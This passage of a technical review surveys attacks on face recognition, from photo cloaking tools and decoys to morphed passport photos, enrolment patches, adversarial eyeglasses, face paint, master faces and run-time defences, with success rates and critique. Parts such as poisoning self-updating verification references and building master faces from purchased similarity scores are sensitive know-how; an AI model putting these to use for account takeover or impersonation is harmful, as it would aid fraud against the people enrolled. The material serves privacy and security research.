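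In the two-dimensional example, clean photos of P point near 0 degrees and the match threshold is a cosine of 0.5. If cloaking has put P's only reference at −75 degrees, a clean query at 0 degrees has a similarity of 0.26 to it, so the system returns no match. If the operator then adds one uncloaked photo at 10 degrees, the same query scores 0.98 against it and the system returns P. The misleading reference is still in the database, but the search uses the closest reference.

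### Fawkes and LowKey

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented the best-known cloaking program. Ideally, a cloak would move the embedding of P's photo $x$ as far as possible from where it started. In practice, Fawkes picks another person T whose photos lie far from P's, takes a photo $x_T$ of that person and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x_T)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,\,x+\delta)<\rho,$$

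where $d$ measures how different the two pictures look and $\rho$ limits that difference. Aiming at a real face speeds up the search and avoids extreme embeddings that an operator could easily spot.

Shan and colleagues assumed that the operator trains a classifier on labelled photos of the people it wants to recognise, including P. This classifier learns to associate P's name with the wrong region of the embedding space, so it identifies a clean photo of P as somebody else. This requires the model to include other people, and in one test, protection rose from 68% with two people in the model to over 99% with more than six.

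When P and the operator used the same extractor, cloaking worked every time. Cloaks worked poorly against other extractors, but computing them on networks hardened against perturbations raised protection to between 95% and 100%. The researchers also tested three commercial services, using 50 photos of one co-author as references and 32 as queries. Cloaks computed on hardened networks prevented every match on Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Face++. Ordinary cloaks prevented all matches on Azure, 34% on Amazon and none on Face++. Photos of one person are weak evidence about a commercial service. Shan and colleagues also acknowledged that they hadn't designed Fawkes for systems that compare similarity, such as Amazon's.

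Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, designed a cloak for such systems. Their tool, also called LowKey, assumes that the operator uses a fixed extractor and looks for the nearest references. Leaving out scaling factors, it chooses the altered photo $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \sum_{i}\Big(\|f_i(G(x))-f_i(G(x'))\|^2+\|f_i(G(x))-f_i(G(B(x')))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,L(x,x').$$

The sum runs over four extractors $f_i$ because a cloak that fools several networks is more likely to fool an unknown one. $G$ preprocesses the image, $B$ blurs it, and $L$ penalises visible change with weight $\alpha$. The blurred term keeps the cloak effective if the operator smooths the image first.

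Cherepanova and colleagues used photos of 530 celebrities, cloaked the references of 100 of them and left the queries clean. For Amazon, they also added a million pictures of strangers. The services recognised the cloaked people at these rates:

| References | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest | Azure, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
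| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The poor result for Fawkes contrasts sharply with its developers' own test. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the developers' test was small, but their own used an early version of Fawkes, from before a major update in April 2021. Both teams got their best results only when every reference photo was cloaked. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photos were uncloaked.

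### Surrounding clean references with decoys

Cloaking new photos does little for people whose clean photos are already in the database. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) therefore proposes crowding out P's clean references with decoys. Volunteers alter their own photos so that the embeddings land near P's, then post them under their own names. Suppose the embedding of a new, clean photo of P is 10 degrees from P's clean reference but 3 degrees from a decoy posted by a volunteer, R. The system then identifies the photo as R. However, P still comes second in a list of candidates, and verification against P still succeeds.

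Each volunteer minimises the distance between the decoy's embedding and a target $v$, within a limit on how much any pixel may change. One of P's own photos remained the closest match in 80% to 90% of searches when all the volunteers used the same photo of P as the target, but in about 20% when each used a randomly chosen photo of P. Using the average of P's embeddings was less effective at keeping P's photos from being the closest match, but it took fewer decoys to remove them from a list of 50 candidates.

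Evtimov and colleagues tested this on 19 people with 50 photos each. With access to the operator's extractor, the volunteers needed two to four decoys for each clean photo. Against Azure, whose model they couldn't inspect, they needed 36 decoys per clean photo and much larger perturbations to bring recognition below 10%. At that rate, someone with 20 clean photos online would need 720 decoys. The researchers recommend the method for creating doubt about who is in a picture, but consider it insufficient for anyone who must not be found.

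Volunteers also take a risk, because a search for P may repeatedly return R if R supplies most of P's decoys. The volunteers therefore have to supply decoys in equal numbers. Shan and colleagues tested a similar idea, in which P runs a second account with altered photos of another face. This kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of P's own photos were uncloaked, although P had to know the operator's extractor. Both methods attack the reference database without changing any of P's references, so a record should include whose entries the attacker altered.

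### The retraining objection

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong et al., 2021) argues that no cloak can protect P for long, because P has to choose a perturbation before posting a photo and can't change it once the photo has been scraped. The operator chooses an extractor later and can switch whenever a better one appears.

They describe this as a game played in rounds. In each round P posts new cloaked photos, and the operator may use everything it has collected so far. If the operator finds an extractor that resists the cloaks from an earlier round, it can build P's references from that round's photos and ignore everything P posted afterwards. Better cloaks on new photos don't help, as long as P's face has changed little. A cloak therefore has to defeat every extractor the operator will ever try. If each new extractor had an independent 20% chance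 of resisting it, the cloak would survive five upgrades only 33% of the time.

To test the argument, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked all the reference photos of one celebrity at a time, for 20 celebrities, and searched for the nearest reference to each clean query photo. Fawkes and LowKey raised an ordinary extractor's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then ran the public cloaking tools on photos of half the people in the dataset and trained the extractor to give cloaked and clean photos of the same person similar embeddings. Its error rate for people who cloaked their photos fell to the average for everyone. A separate network detected cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so an operator could discard them or scrutinize the people who post them.

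An operator can also wait for a newer extractor. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the extractor it was computed on. Version 1.0 worked against several established extractors, but failed against MagFace, a newer one, and a face-trained version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against the face-trained CLIP.

The dates support the case for waiting less well than Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest. MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, so Fawkes failed against an extractor that already existed. LowKey, from January 2021, still worked against the later MagFace. Their better evidence that perturbations lose their effect over time comes from general image recognition, where perturbations computed on leading networks from 2015 fooled other networks of the period but had almost no effect on much later ones. The order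 of release hardly matters to the operator, though, because any extractor that resists the perturbations will work.

Switching to a better cloak didn't restore protection. When half of a person's references carried the old Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the extractor's error rate was only 6%, although the new cloak alone defeated it completely. A single uncloaked photo also greatly weakened protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that an operator could limit the references to photos posted before the first cloaking tools came out. This would work for most adults, but probably less well for people who were children at the time, since even recent algorithms often fail to match photos of people in their early teens with photos of them as adults.

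Evtimov and colleagues had seen some reason for optimism because hardening a network against perturbations usually makes it less accurate for everybody, so operators might not want to do it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by running MagFace first and using the resistant extractor only when MagFace's best match was weak. Fewer than 2% of clean queries needed both, and overall accuracy was at least as good as MagFace's alone. They also considered a cloak with a secret random component for each user, which might stop an operator from learning to resist it by experimenting with the public tool. Nobody had built one at the time, and it would not help against an operator who waits for a better extractor.

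Shan and colleagues conceded in 2020 that Fawkes was not future-proof. They called it a first step and expected cloaks to improve along with recognition systems. The objection is that later improvements don't protect photos an operator has already scraped. A cloak might still keep working against an operator that never upgrades, or one that has deleted the photos and kept only the embeddings, since a new extractor needs the original photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that using curated datasets, with one person cloaking at a time, may have made the operator's task easier. Other choices favoured the person cloaking. The photos were already aligned, so the cloaks didn't have to survive an unknown preprocessing step, and only the closest match counted as recognition.

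### Databases that absorb query images

Some verification systems automatically add each photo they accept to the user's references, to keep up with changes such as ageing or a new beard. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes how a fraudster can exploit this to gain lasting access to someone else's account.

Suppose P's reference is at 0 degrees and the fraudster, Q, is at 90. Q presents a disguised face at 55 degrees. The system accepts it as P, with a similarity of 0.57, and stores it as a second reference. Q's undisguised face is now 35 degrees from a reference, scores 0.82 and passes. P's face is still accepted, so P has no reason to suspect anything.

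If the system instead compared queries with the average of its references, that average would now be at 27.5 degrees. Q's own face would score 0.46 and fail, and Q would have to submit another disguised sample. Such differences may explain why some classifiers were much more vulnerable than others. A single poisoned sample succeeded more than 40% of the time against the weakest classifier.

*Biometric Backdoors* proposes a countermeasure that looks for a series of updates that push the reference in a similar direction. For a single sample, it can be set to miss about 7% of attacks and wrongly reject about 7% of genuine updates. After two samples, it detected more than 99% of attacks. The fraudster's photos enter the system as queries, but the attack targets the reference database, so it belongs under stage 4.

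Operators can use the same kind of updating against people who alter their photos. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) considers an operator who starts with one photo of P and searches online for P's other pictures, all of them altered. Under the DynTracker strategy, the operator adds each picture recognised as P to the database and searches again. Suppose the operator has an unaltered reference at 0 degrees, and two altered photos lie at 55 and 70 degrees. At first, only the photo at 55 degrees matches. Once the operator has stored it, the photo at 70 degrees is 15 degrees from a reference and scores 0.97, so it matches too.

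Fan and colleagues think DynTracker succeeds because existing tools tend to alter all of a person's photos in similar ways. Clip2Protect, which uses a generative model to add protective make-up to photos, protected fewer than 20% of the pictures. Fan and colleagues' tool, DivTrackee, guides each alteration with a different image, chosen at random from a pool, and penalises similarity to the photos it has already altered. It consistently increased protection success by more than 40%.

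DivTrackee's immediate target is query matching, because the operator uses the altered photos as queries and adds them to the database only if the protection fails. DynTracker also carries a risk for the operator. If the system mistakes a stranger for P, the stranger's photo would enter the database and could attract further false matches. Fan and colleagues include a limit on false matches in the operator's goal, but an operator working with unlabelled photos would need some way to check the matches.

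### Newer cloaks and the side they alter

Developers usually present newer cloaks as tools to apply to a photo before posting it, which suggests an attack on the reference database. Their experiments don't always test that, so it helps to check whether the researchers altered the photos in the database or those used to search it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, tested cloaking on both reference and search photos. Protego learns a protective pattern for each user and fits it to the pose and expression in each photo. Older cloaks often move a person's photos to the same wrong region, where they still match each other. For example, if P's cloaked reference is at −75 degrees and the operator searches with another cloaked photo at −72 degrees, the similarity is 0.999.

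Protego therefore also pushes the cloaked photos away from each other. It maximises the determinant of a matrix containing the similarities between their embeddings. For two embeddings of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the determinant is

$$1-\cos^2\theta=\sin^2\theta,$$

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

Wang and colleagues measured recall, the share of a person's database photos that a search returns when the number of results equals the number of those photos. They tested 20 celebrities in each of two datasets:

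| Photos altered | Recall, FaceScrub | Recall, LFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.68% | 70.09% |
| References only, or queries only | at most 1.05% | at most 2.22% |
| Both | 18.09% | 20.00% |

Recall makes the attack look more effective than it is. For a celebrity with 92 photos in the database, 18% recall still gives about 17 correct results, more than enough to identify the person. The main test also used a fairly weak extractor. The strongest one in the researchers' collection found 97% of unaltered FaceScrub photos.

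Wang and colleagues call tests that alter only the query or only the references unrealistic, because a database will contain some altered photos and an operator may search with others. But if P has cloaked every photo online and a street camera takes the picture, the system compares a clean query with altered references. A more demanding test would leave a few clean references in the database and search with a clean photo.

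*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaceCloak, which needs only one photo of the user. It generates eight synthetic pictures of the same person and uses them to compute a pattern that works on all of that person's photos. The paper begins with the problem of scraped photos, but its tests put clean photos in the database and searched with cloaked ones. On average, the closest match was the wrong person in 85% to 88% of searches on one dataset and about 81% on the other.

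These figures measure an attack on query matching. Two photos are equally similar whichever one is the query, but the query determines which strangers' photos compete with P's to be the closest match. If the query is altered, the competitors are strangers near its new position, whereas if it is clean, they are strangers near P's real position, where there may be few. Yahn and colleagues therefore leave open how well FaceCloak would corrupt a database.

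*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses operators who try to remove the cloak. Its tool, ARFP, makes the cloak depend on a secret key, so that the user can recover the original photo. ARFP is trained to resist a second network that tries to undo the cloak. After three kinds of restoration attack, ARFP still prevented 86.5% to 93.4% of matches, compared with 10.1% to 23.1% for Fawkes.

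Zhang and colleagues don't state plainly which side they altered. They computed the protection from one set of photos and evaluated it on a separate query set, which suggests altered queries. The tests by stage therefore look like this:

| Tool | Photos altered in the tests | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, LowKey | References | Reference database (4) |
| FoggySight | Other people's references | Reference database (4) |
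| DivTrackee | Queries | Query matching (5) |
| Protego | References, queries or both | Stages 4 and 5, in separate records |
| FaceCloak | Queries | Query matching (5) |
| ARFP | Probably queries | Probably query matching (5) |

ARFP addresses part of the retraining objection because its design accounts for an operator who studies the cloak. However, Zhang and colleagues tested attempts to restore the photos, which differs from training an extractor to recognise people despite the cloak. An operator who can run ARFP could make its own training pairs under many keys. The secret key also would not prevent a future extractor from being less sensitive to the perturbation.

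### Morphs and triggers at enrolment

Passport offices and employers usually get reference images from the people themselves, so an attacker may be able to submit a misleading one. Grother's example of a passport photo blended from two faces is one such attack, called face morphing. Some methods blend the images, while others use a generative model to create a face whose embedding lies between those of the two people. If P's embedding is at 0 degrees and Q's is at 90, an ideal morph is at 45 degrees and has a similarity of 0.71 to each.

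Morphs become less effective as more people share them. If the embeddings of $k$ people are perpendicular and have length 1, the direction midway between them has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{k}$ to each, which is 0.5 for four people and 0.32 for ten. With a threshold of 0.5, an ideal morph could match at most four of them. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar limit for UniID, an earlier method that enrols a disguised face for several attackers to use. Its success rate dropped almost to zero when ten attackers shared the face.

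Chen and colleagues remove the limit with FIBA, an attack in which an insider enrols while wearing a specially designed patch. Anyone who later wears the same patch can pass as the insider, because the patch replaces many of the features that the extractor uses to tell people apart. The designer doesn't need photos of the people who will later wear it.

The researchers call FIBA a backdoor, and the patch does act as a trigger. Unlike backdoors planted during training, however, FIBA leaves the extractor unchanged. It corrupts the insider's reference, so it belongs under stage 4. The insider must be a willing accomplice who is entitled to enrol, which breaks the assumption that the attacker has no special access. The system would record every intruder under the insider's name, which might deter some potential accomplices.

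Chen and colleagues tested FIBA on six extractors, five commercial services and three physical devices, and reported success rates of up to 100%, including on devices that check whether a face is live. These are the best results across settings, so they don't show how often an attempt would succeed. Supervised enrolment should stop both attacks in most cases, because staff who take the photo themselves prevent anyone from submitting a morph and can ask the person to remove a patch.

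## Attacks on query matching

An operator with a sound feature extractor and a correct reference for P can still fail to recognise P in a particular picture. The attacker changes only the query image, either by altering what the camera sees or by editing the finished photo. Wenger and colleagues point out that this approach suits people who believe the operator already has accurate photos of them.

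### Dodging and impersonation as conditions on the embedding

Let $u=f(G(x'))$ be the embedding of the altered query, $v_P$ and $v_Q$ the references for P and Q, and $\tau$ the match threshold. Dodging succeeds if

$$\cos(u,v_P)<\tau.$$

If the operator holds several references for P, this has to be true of all of them. Impersonating Q succeeds if

$$\cos(u,v_Q)\ge\tau,$$

although a system that searches a whole database also requires $v_Q$ to be the closest reference.

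In the two-dimensional example, P's reference is at 0 degrees, Q's is at 90 and the threshold is 0.5. If P's altered query is at −75 degrees, its similarity is 0.26 to P and −0.97 to Q, so the system returns no match. At +75 degrees, the similarity to P is still 0.26, but the similarity to Q is 0.97, so the system returns Q. An attacker who only lowers the similarity to P doesn't control which of these happens, so a dodge can implicate a bystander. In several hundred dimensions, an altered query is much less likely to match any given bystander, but a large database contains many bystanders.

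### What a worn pattern loses on the way to the extractor

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 papers on physical attacks and describes how a pattern degrades when it is printed and captured by a camera. Printed colours differ from those on a screen, and paper and silk hold ink differently. Lighting, distance, viewing angle and the camera's resolution then alter the image further.

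Designers try to build these losses into the optimisation. For a pattern $p$ worn by the person in photo $x$, a typical dodging objective is

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\cos\big(f(G(t(x,p))),\,v_P\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(p)+\mu\,\mathrm{NPS}(p).$$

$t$ is a random change of pose, position or lighting, drawn from a set $T$. Averaging over many such changes, called expectation over transformation, favours patterns that work under most of them. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth areas of colour over fine detail that a camera would blur. The non-printability score $\mathrm{NPS}$ is zero for colours the printer can reproduce and grows as colours move away from them. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much each penalty counts.

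The average covers only the conditions the designer included. For example, a pattern optimised for head turns of up to 15 degrees may fail at 30.

### Eyeglass frames and a hat sticker

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues designed patterned eyeglass frames, using penalties to keep the pattern smooth and printable. They printed it on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, and the frames covered about 6.5% of the aligned face image, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). Three of the researchers wore the frames, and each avoided correct identification at least 80% of the time.

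The success of impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time, and a woman passed as a man 88% of the time, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. The networks could also recognize at most 143 people, which makes impersonating a chosen person easier than in a search through millions. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), used a generative network to design the frames. According to Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the original frames don't work against newer recognition models.

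In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked a stronger extractor, trained with ArcFace, using a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. They modelled how the paper bends around the forehead and tilts with the hat, and varied both slightly during optimisation. They left out the printability score because it made no difference in their experiments. When they also optimised the sticker's position, the sticker always moved down towards the eyes, and the finished patterns looked like raised eyebrows.

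Ten people aged 5 to 36 wore the hat with and without their own sticker, facing the camera in even light. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's reference by more than 0.5. The two smaller reductions were both for children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with.

Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because success depends on the operator's threshold. For this extractor, the threshold ranged from 0.328 at a permitted false match rate of 10% to 0.823 at 0.1%. Nine of the ten stickers brought the wearer's similarity to their own reference below 0.2, so the system would not have recognised those wearers at any threshold in that range. In nearly every case, the wearer was also more similar to the closest of 1,000 strangers than to their own reference. The system would name that stranger only if the similarity between them reached the threshold.

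This was a white-box attack that required computing a separate sticker for each person. The wearer also had to pull the hat down to the eyes, which a guard might notice.

### Projected light

Projected light leaves nothing on the face and can change from moment to moment. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which a projector cast computed patterns onto the faces of 50 people. The attack worked against two open-source systems and one commercial system, in white-box and black-box settings. The projector needed calibrating so that each part of the pattern fell on the intended part of the face, which limits the attack to someone who stays fairly still in front of a known camera.

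*Invisible Mask* (2018) used infrared light, which bystanders can't see. For impersonation, an algorithm calculated which spots of light would bring the wearer's embedding close enough to the target's for a match, and the wearer adjusted the device until it produced those spots. The experimenter found that this calibration mattered a great deal.

The dodging test needs a separate record as an attack on preprocessing, although both attacks used the same kind of device. The light prevented the software from detecting a face in any frame, so the matcher never received an embedding to compare.

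### Face paint

Attacks that use hats, printed frames or projectors require equipment. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that anyone could paint on their own face. They restricted it to stripes or chevrons and optimised only the colours, width and angle. The same design had to work on every face, and they had to create it without a photo of the user or knowledge of the operator's extractor.

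They first tested the designs on pictures in which an image generator had painted the faces, then on 20 volunteers, whom they photographed in five poses and at two distances. Painting took five to ten minutes. The best chevron pattern had very different effects in the two tests:

| Extractor | Recognised, generated paint | Recognised, real paint |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 3.5% | 55.3% |
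| IResNet50 | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | 16.8% | 97.2% |
| TransFace | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| Average of ten extractors | 26.2% | 80.2% |

Without paint, the volunteers' average was 99.5%, and a random pattern lowered it only to 94.9%. The optimisation therefore had an effect on real faces, but a far smaller one than the generated images suggested. Part of the gap may come from the volunteers' photos, which were sharp and evenly lit. The researchers also took all of each person's photos on the same day, which makes recognition easier.

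Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the simulation generally ranked patterns and extractors correctly, but this is doubtful for extractors. IResNet18 and IResNet100 were among the five most affected in simulation but were the two most accurate on real paint. The researchers also attribute the resistance to larger network size and to transformers, a newer type of network, but IResNet18 is the smallest of its family and performed best.

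Several volunteers reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. The researchers suspect that phones use a strict threshold, so a moderate drop in similarity is enough to prevent a match. For the same reason, they expect the paint to work better against searches of very large databases, though they didn't test this.

### From a substitute model to an unseen one

A perturbation computed on a substitute model transfers only as far as that model agrees with the operator's extractor. The approximation used earlier, in which an extractor's output is a weighted sum of the pixels, shows how much agreement matters. Suppose pixel $i$ affects the operator's similarity score with weight $h_i$, and the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that the substitute recommends. If that direction is right for a share $a$ of the pixels, counted by weight, the score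 falls by

$$\varepsilon\,(2a-1)\sum_i|h_i|.$$

Complete agreement gives the full effect, 60% agreement gives a fifth of it, and 50% gives nothing.

Most methods for improving transfer try to avoid changes that fool only the substitute. Some resize and pad the photo at random before each step, some switch off random parts of the substitute, and others use several substitutes at once.

*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that a transferred impersonation often fails to hide the attacker. In the toy example, any query between 30 and 60 degrees matches both P and Q. Suppose P's altered photo lands at 65 degrees on the substitute, where it matches only Q, but at 40 degrees on the operator's extractor, which responds less strongly to the alteration. Its similarity is then 0.64 to Q and 0.77 to P, so verification against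 Q still succeeds, but a database search returns P.

Zhou and colleagues measured this using a small network, MobileFace, as the substitute, and tested on two unseen extractors, IR152 and FaceNet. Each pixel could change by at most 10 of its 255 brightness levels. The thresholds gave a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Dodges MobileFace | Dodges IR152 | Dodges FaceNet | Impersonates, average of unseen extractors |
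|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation only | 99.2% | 2.2% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Both aims at once | 100% | 3.9% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Both aims, with pruning | 100% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 26.6% |

The first row would mislead anyone who tested only on the substitute, because almost every impersonation there was also a dodge. The researchers' own method, pruning, removes the smallest pixel changes, which contribute least to the impersonation, and uses those pixels for changes that favour dodging. Compared with pursuing both aims without it, pruning nearly doubled the dodging rate against IR152 and raised it by more than a third against FaceNet, without reducing impersonation. IR152 still matched more than nine in ten of the altered photos to the attacker.

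An intruder who gets through a door as Q could therefore still appear in the results when investigators use the door camera's picture to search a larger database. This is consistent with the earlier argument that dodging is easier than impersonation, because the first attack was not designed for dodging.

Attackers who can query the operator's system don't have to rely on transfer alone. One earlier method searches for the place on the face where an ordinary, unaltered sticker works best. In *SAP-DIFF*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to design a mask-shaped patch and refine it after each response. They report an average improvement of 45.66% in the impersonation rate over earlier methods, with about 40% fewer queries. They call the attack black-box, but it assumes that each query returns the full embedding. An access gate that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" gives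 attackers far less information.

### Master faces

A master face is a face image that matches many people. Given a collection of faces with embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_n$, it is the image $b$ that maximises the number of $v_j$ with $\cos(f(G(b)),v_j)\ge\tau$. Such images can exist because embeddings aren't spread evenly over all directions, so an embedding in a crowded region is close to those of many people. The attacker needs no photo of the victim and tries a few master faces in turn.

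Early master faces worked on extractors that were already outdated. Follow-up studies found that against modern extractors they did no better than presenting the faces of random strangers, which succeeds within $k$ attempts with a probability of roughly $k$ times the false match rate. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, showed that master faces can do better if the attacker knows which commercial service the operator uses, because the attacker can then buy access to that service and use it to score pairs of their own images.

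Those scores reveal how the service's face embeddings are positioned relative to each other. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the unknown embeddings, the table of pairwise similarities is $A^{\top}A$. Any matrix $L$ with $L^{\top}L=A^{\top}A$ equals $A$ apart from a rotation or reflection, which leaves every angle unchanged. The attacker can therefore find regions where many faces lie close together without knowing the true embeddings. Paik and Hwang choose a set of points that together cover as many faces as possible, then generate a face for each point.

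They tested the attack on photos from LFW, a standard research dataset, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.01%:

| System | Attempts | Random strangers succeed | Master faces succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, an open model | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% |

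Buying the scores from Amazon cost about $100. They seem to be essential, because master faces computed on a different model succeeded against Amazon only 0.039% of the time in five attempts, slightly less often than random strangers' faces.

The largest improvement the researchers report, 9.5-fold, is less reliable than these figures. With ElasticFace at a false match rate of 0.001%, the success rate rose from 0.008% to 0.076%, which is at most about ten of the 13,233 photos in LFW. On a second dataset, the improvement at the same setting was fourfold.

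Even the higher success rates are low for an attack on one account, but the chance of a match is greater when a door opens for any of $N$ enrolled people. If a set of attempts matches each person independently with probability $\rho$, the chance of at least one match is $1-(1-\rho)^N$. With 100 people and 30 attempts, the Amazon figures give about 56% for master faces and 26% for random strangers. An operator who searches a database would normally set a stricter threshold, which lowers both percentages.

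The master faces for Amazon looked like white men but also matched women and people of other ethnic groups, so human judgments of resemblance are evidently a poor guide to which faces a master face will match. Paik and Hwang submitted the images digitally; a printed or displayed version would also have to get past any liveness check. They suggest that services add random noise to their scores, which would make the crowded regions harder to locate.

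Master faces belong in stage 5 because they leave the extractor and the references intact, but they don't fit the usual split between targeted and untargeted attacks. The attacker wants to impersonate a specific person only when attacking a single account. Otherwise, any enrolled person will do. The record should list the target identity as "any enrolled person".

### Defences at run time

An operator can train the extractor to resist altered queries, clean each query before matching it, or try to detect and reject altered ones. Adversarial training takes the first approach by teaching the network with perturbed images. Purification cleans the query, for instance with a network trained to restore damaged images or, more crudely, by blurring.

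*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) reports a competition at that year's International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that tested all of these. Competitors received examples of ten attacks. The organisers used four attacks in the final test, three of which were not among the ten. Two of the four, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, were gradient-based perturbations computed on a substitute model. The other two damaged the image directly, one by drawing a grid of black lines over the face and the other by changing the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible marks.

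The best detector missed 0.19% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean ones. Another flagged only 0.43% of clean images but missed 8.73% of the attacks, mostly because it performed poorly on the grid. False alarms matter more in practice than in a competition. If one query in a thousand were an attack, the best detector would raise about 35 false alarms for every attack it caught.

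The second part of the competition measured how often attacks succeeded against complete recognition systems. The first row below gives the equal error rate on clean images, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The other rows give the attacks' success rates.

| Test | Blurring | Restoration network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
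| Clean images, equal error rate | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Dodging, black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging, altered bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |

The system that used blurring won, but the results are weak evidence about blurring itself, because each team used a different extractor and the winner's was by far the most accurate on clean images. The restoration network did better against PI-FGSM. The adversarially trained system was wrong on 39% of clean comparisons, where guessing would be wrong on 50%, so its poor results are not evidence against adversarial training in general.

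Tremoço and colleagues also conclude that dodging did more damage than impersonation for every team. That is true of the averages, but the dodging tests included the grid and the altered bits, which the impersonation tests did not. On the two perturbations used in both sets of tests, dodging succeeded more often against blurring and restoration, and slightly less often against the adversarially trained system.

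The attacks in the competition were fixed in advance, but a real attacker who learns of a defence can optimise against it. If the operator blurs every query, the attacker can include blurred copies in the optimisation, as LowKey does for reference photos. Wang, Yao and colleagues consider patches a way around adversarial training and purification, which often weaken faint changes spread over the whole image. Zhou and colleagues found that their pruning method also raised success rates against three adversarially trained extractors, and raised dodging rates after JPEG compression, which removes some fine detail. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mention a 3D-printed face covering, AT3D, that can get past both the matcher and the spoofing check. Wenger and colleagues observed in 2021 that researchers regularly published defences against evasion and others then broke them.

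## Attacks that fit more than one stage

The recording procedure classifies each attack by the component that the attacker wants to fail. This works well for Komkov and Petiushko's hat sticker, which they optimised against one extractor. Other attacks could reasonably be filed under either of two components, and careful people may choose differently. A stated rule for each kind of case keeps the records consistent, even where the choice is partly a convention.

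### Rules for five ambiguous cases

A worn pattern always enters at image collection, but it may target the detector or the matcher. If the designers state what they optimised the pattern to do, that determines the stage. Otherwise, the attack belongs to the first component in the pipeline that received enough information to do its job and still gave a wrong result. If the detector misses a face that a person can plainly see, the attack belongs under preprocessing (2a). If the detector returns a good crop but the embedding doesn't match, the attack belongs under query matching (5).

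The same test resolves two overlaps in the framework, masks and camera stickers, which Wenger and colleagues discuss under both image collection and preprocessing. A person could still find the face in a picture taken through a translucent sticker but not an opaque one, so the translucent sticker belongs under preprocessing and the opaque one under image collection. A mask that hides the whole face also belongs under image collection, because it leaves too little of the face for any later component to process.

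Anonymised photos are harder to classify because no component fails. The detector finds a face, the extractor describes it accurately, and the matcher correctly finds no match with P. Wenger and colleagues put anonymisation under preprocessing on the condition that $G(x')\neq G(x)$, meaning the altered photo gives a different crop. But a faint perturbation aimed at the embedding also changes the crop. A more useful test is whether someone who knows P would still recognise P in the photo. If not, the attack is identity removal (2b). If so, it belongs under stage 4 or 5, depending on how the operator uses the photo. This rule would probably move one of the four tools listed under 2b out of that category, because Wenger and colleagues describe its changes as imperceptible.

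One operator may use an altered photo as a reference while another uses the same photo as a query, so the attack needs two records, one under stage 4 and one under stage 5. Fan and colleagues make the same distinction between "gallery-target" and "query-target" tools. In their preliminary test on one celebrity, an operator searched for photos altered with DiffAM, a tool that adds protective make-up. The operator found 27% of them with a clean reference photo, but 82% when the reference also had DiffAM make-up. If nobody knows how an operator will use a photo, the record should say "4 or 5, depending on use".

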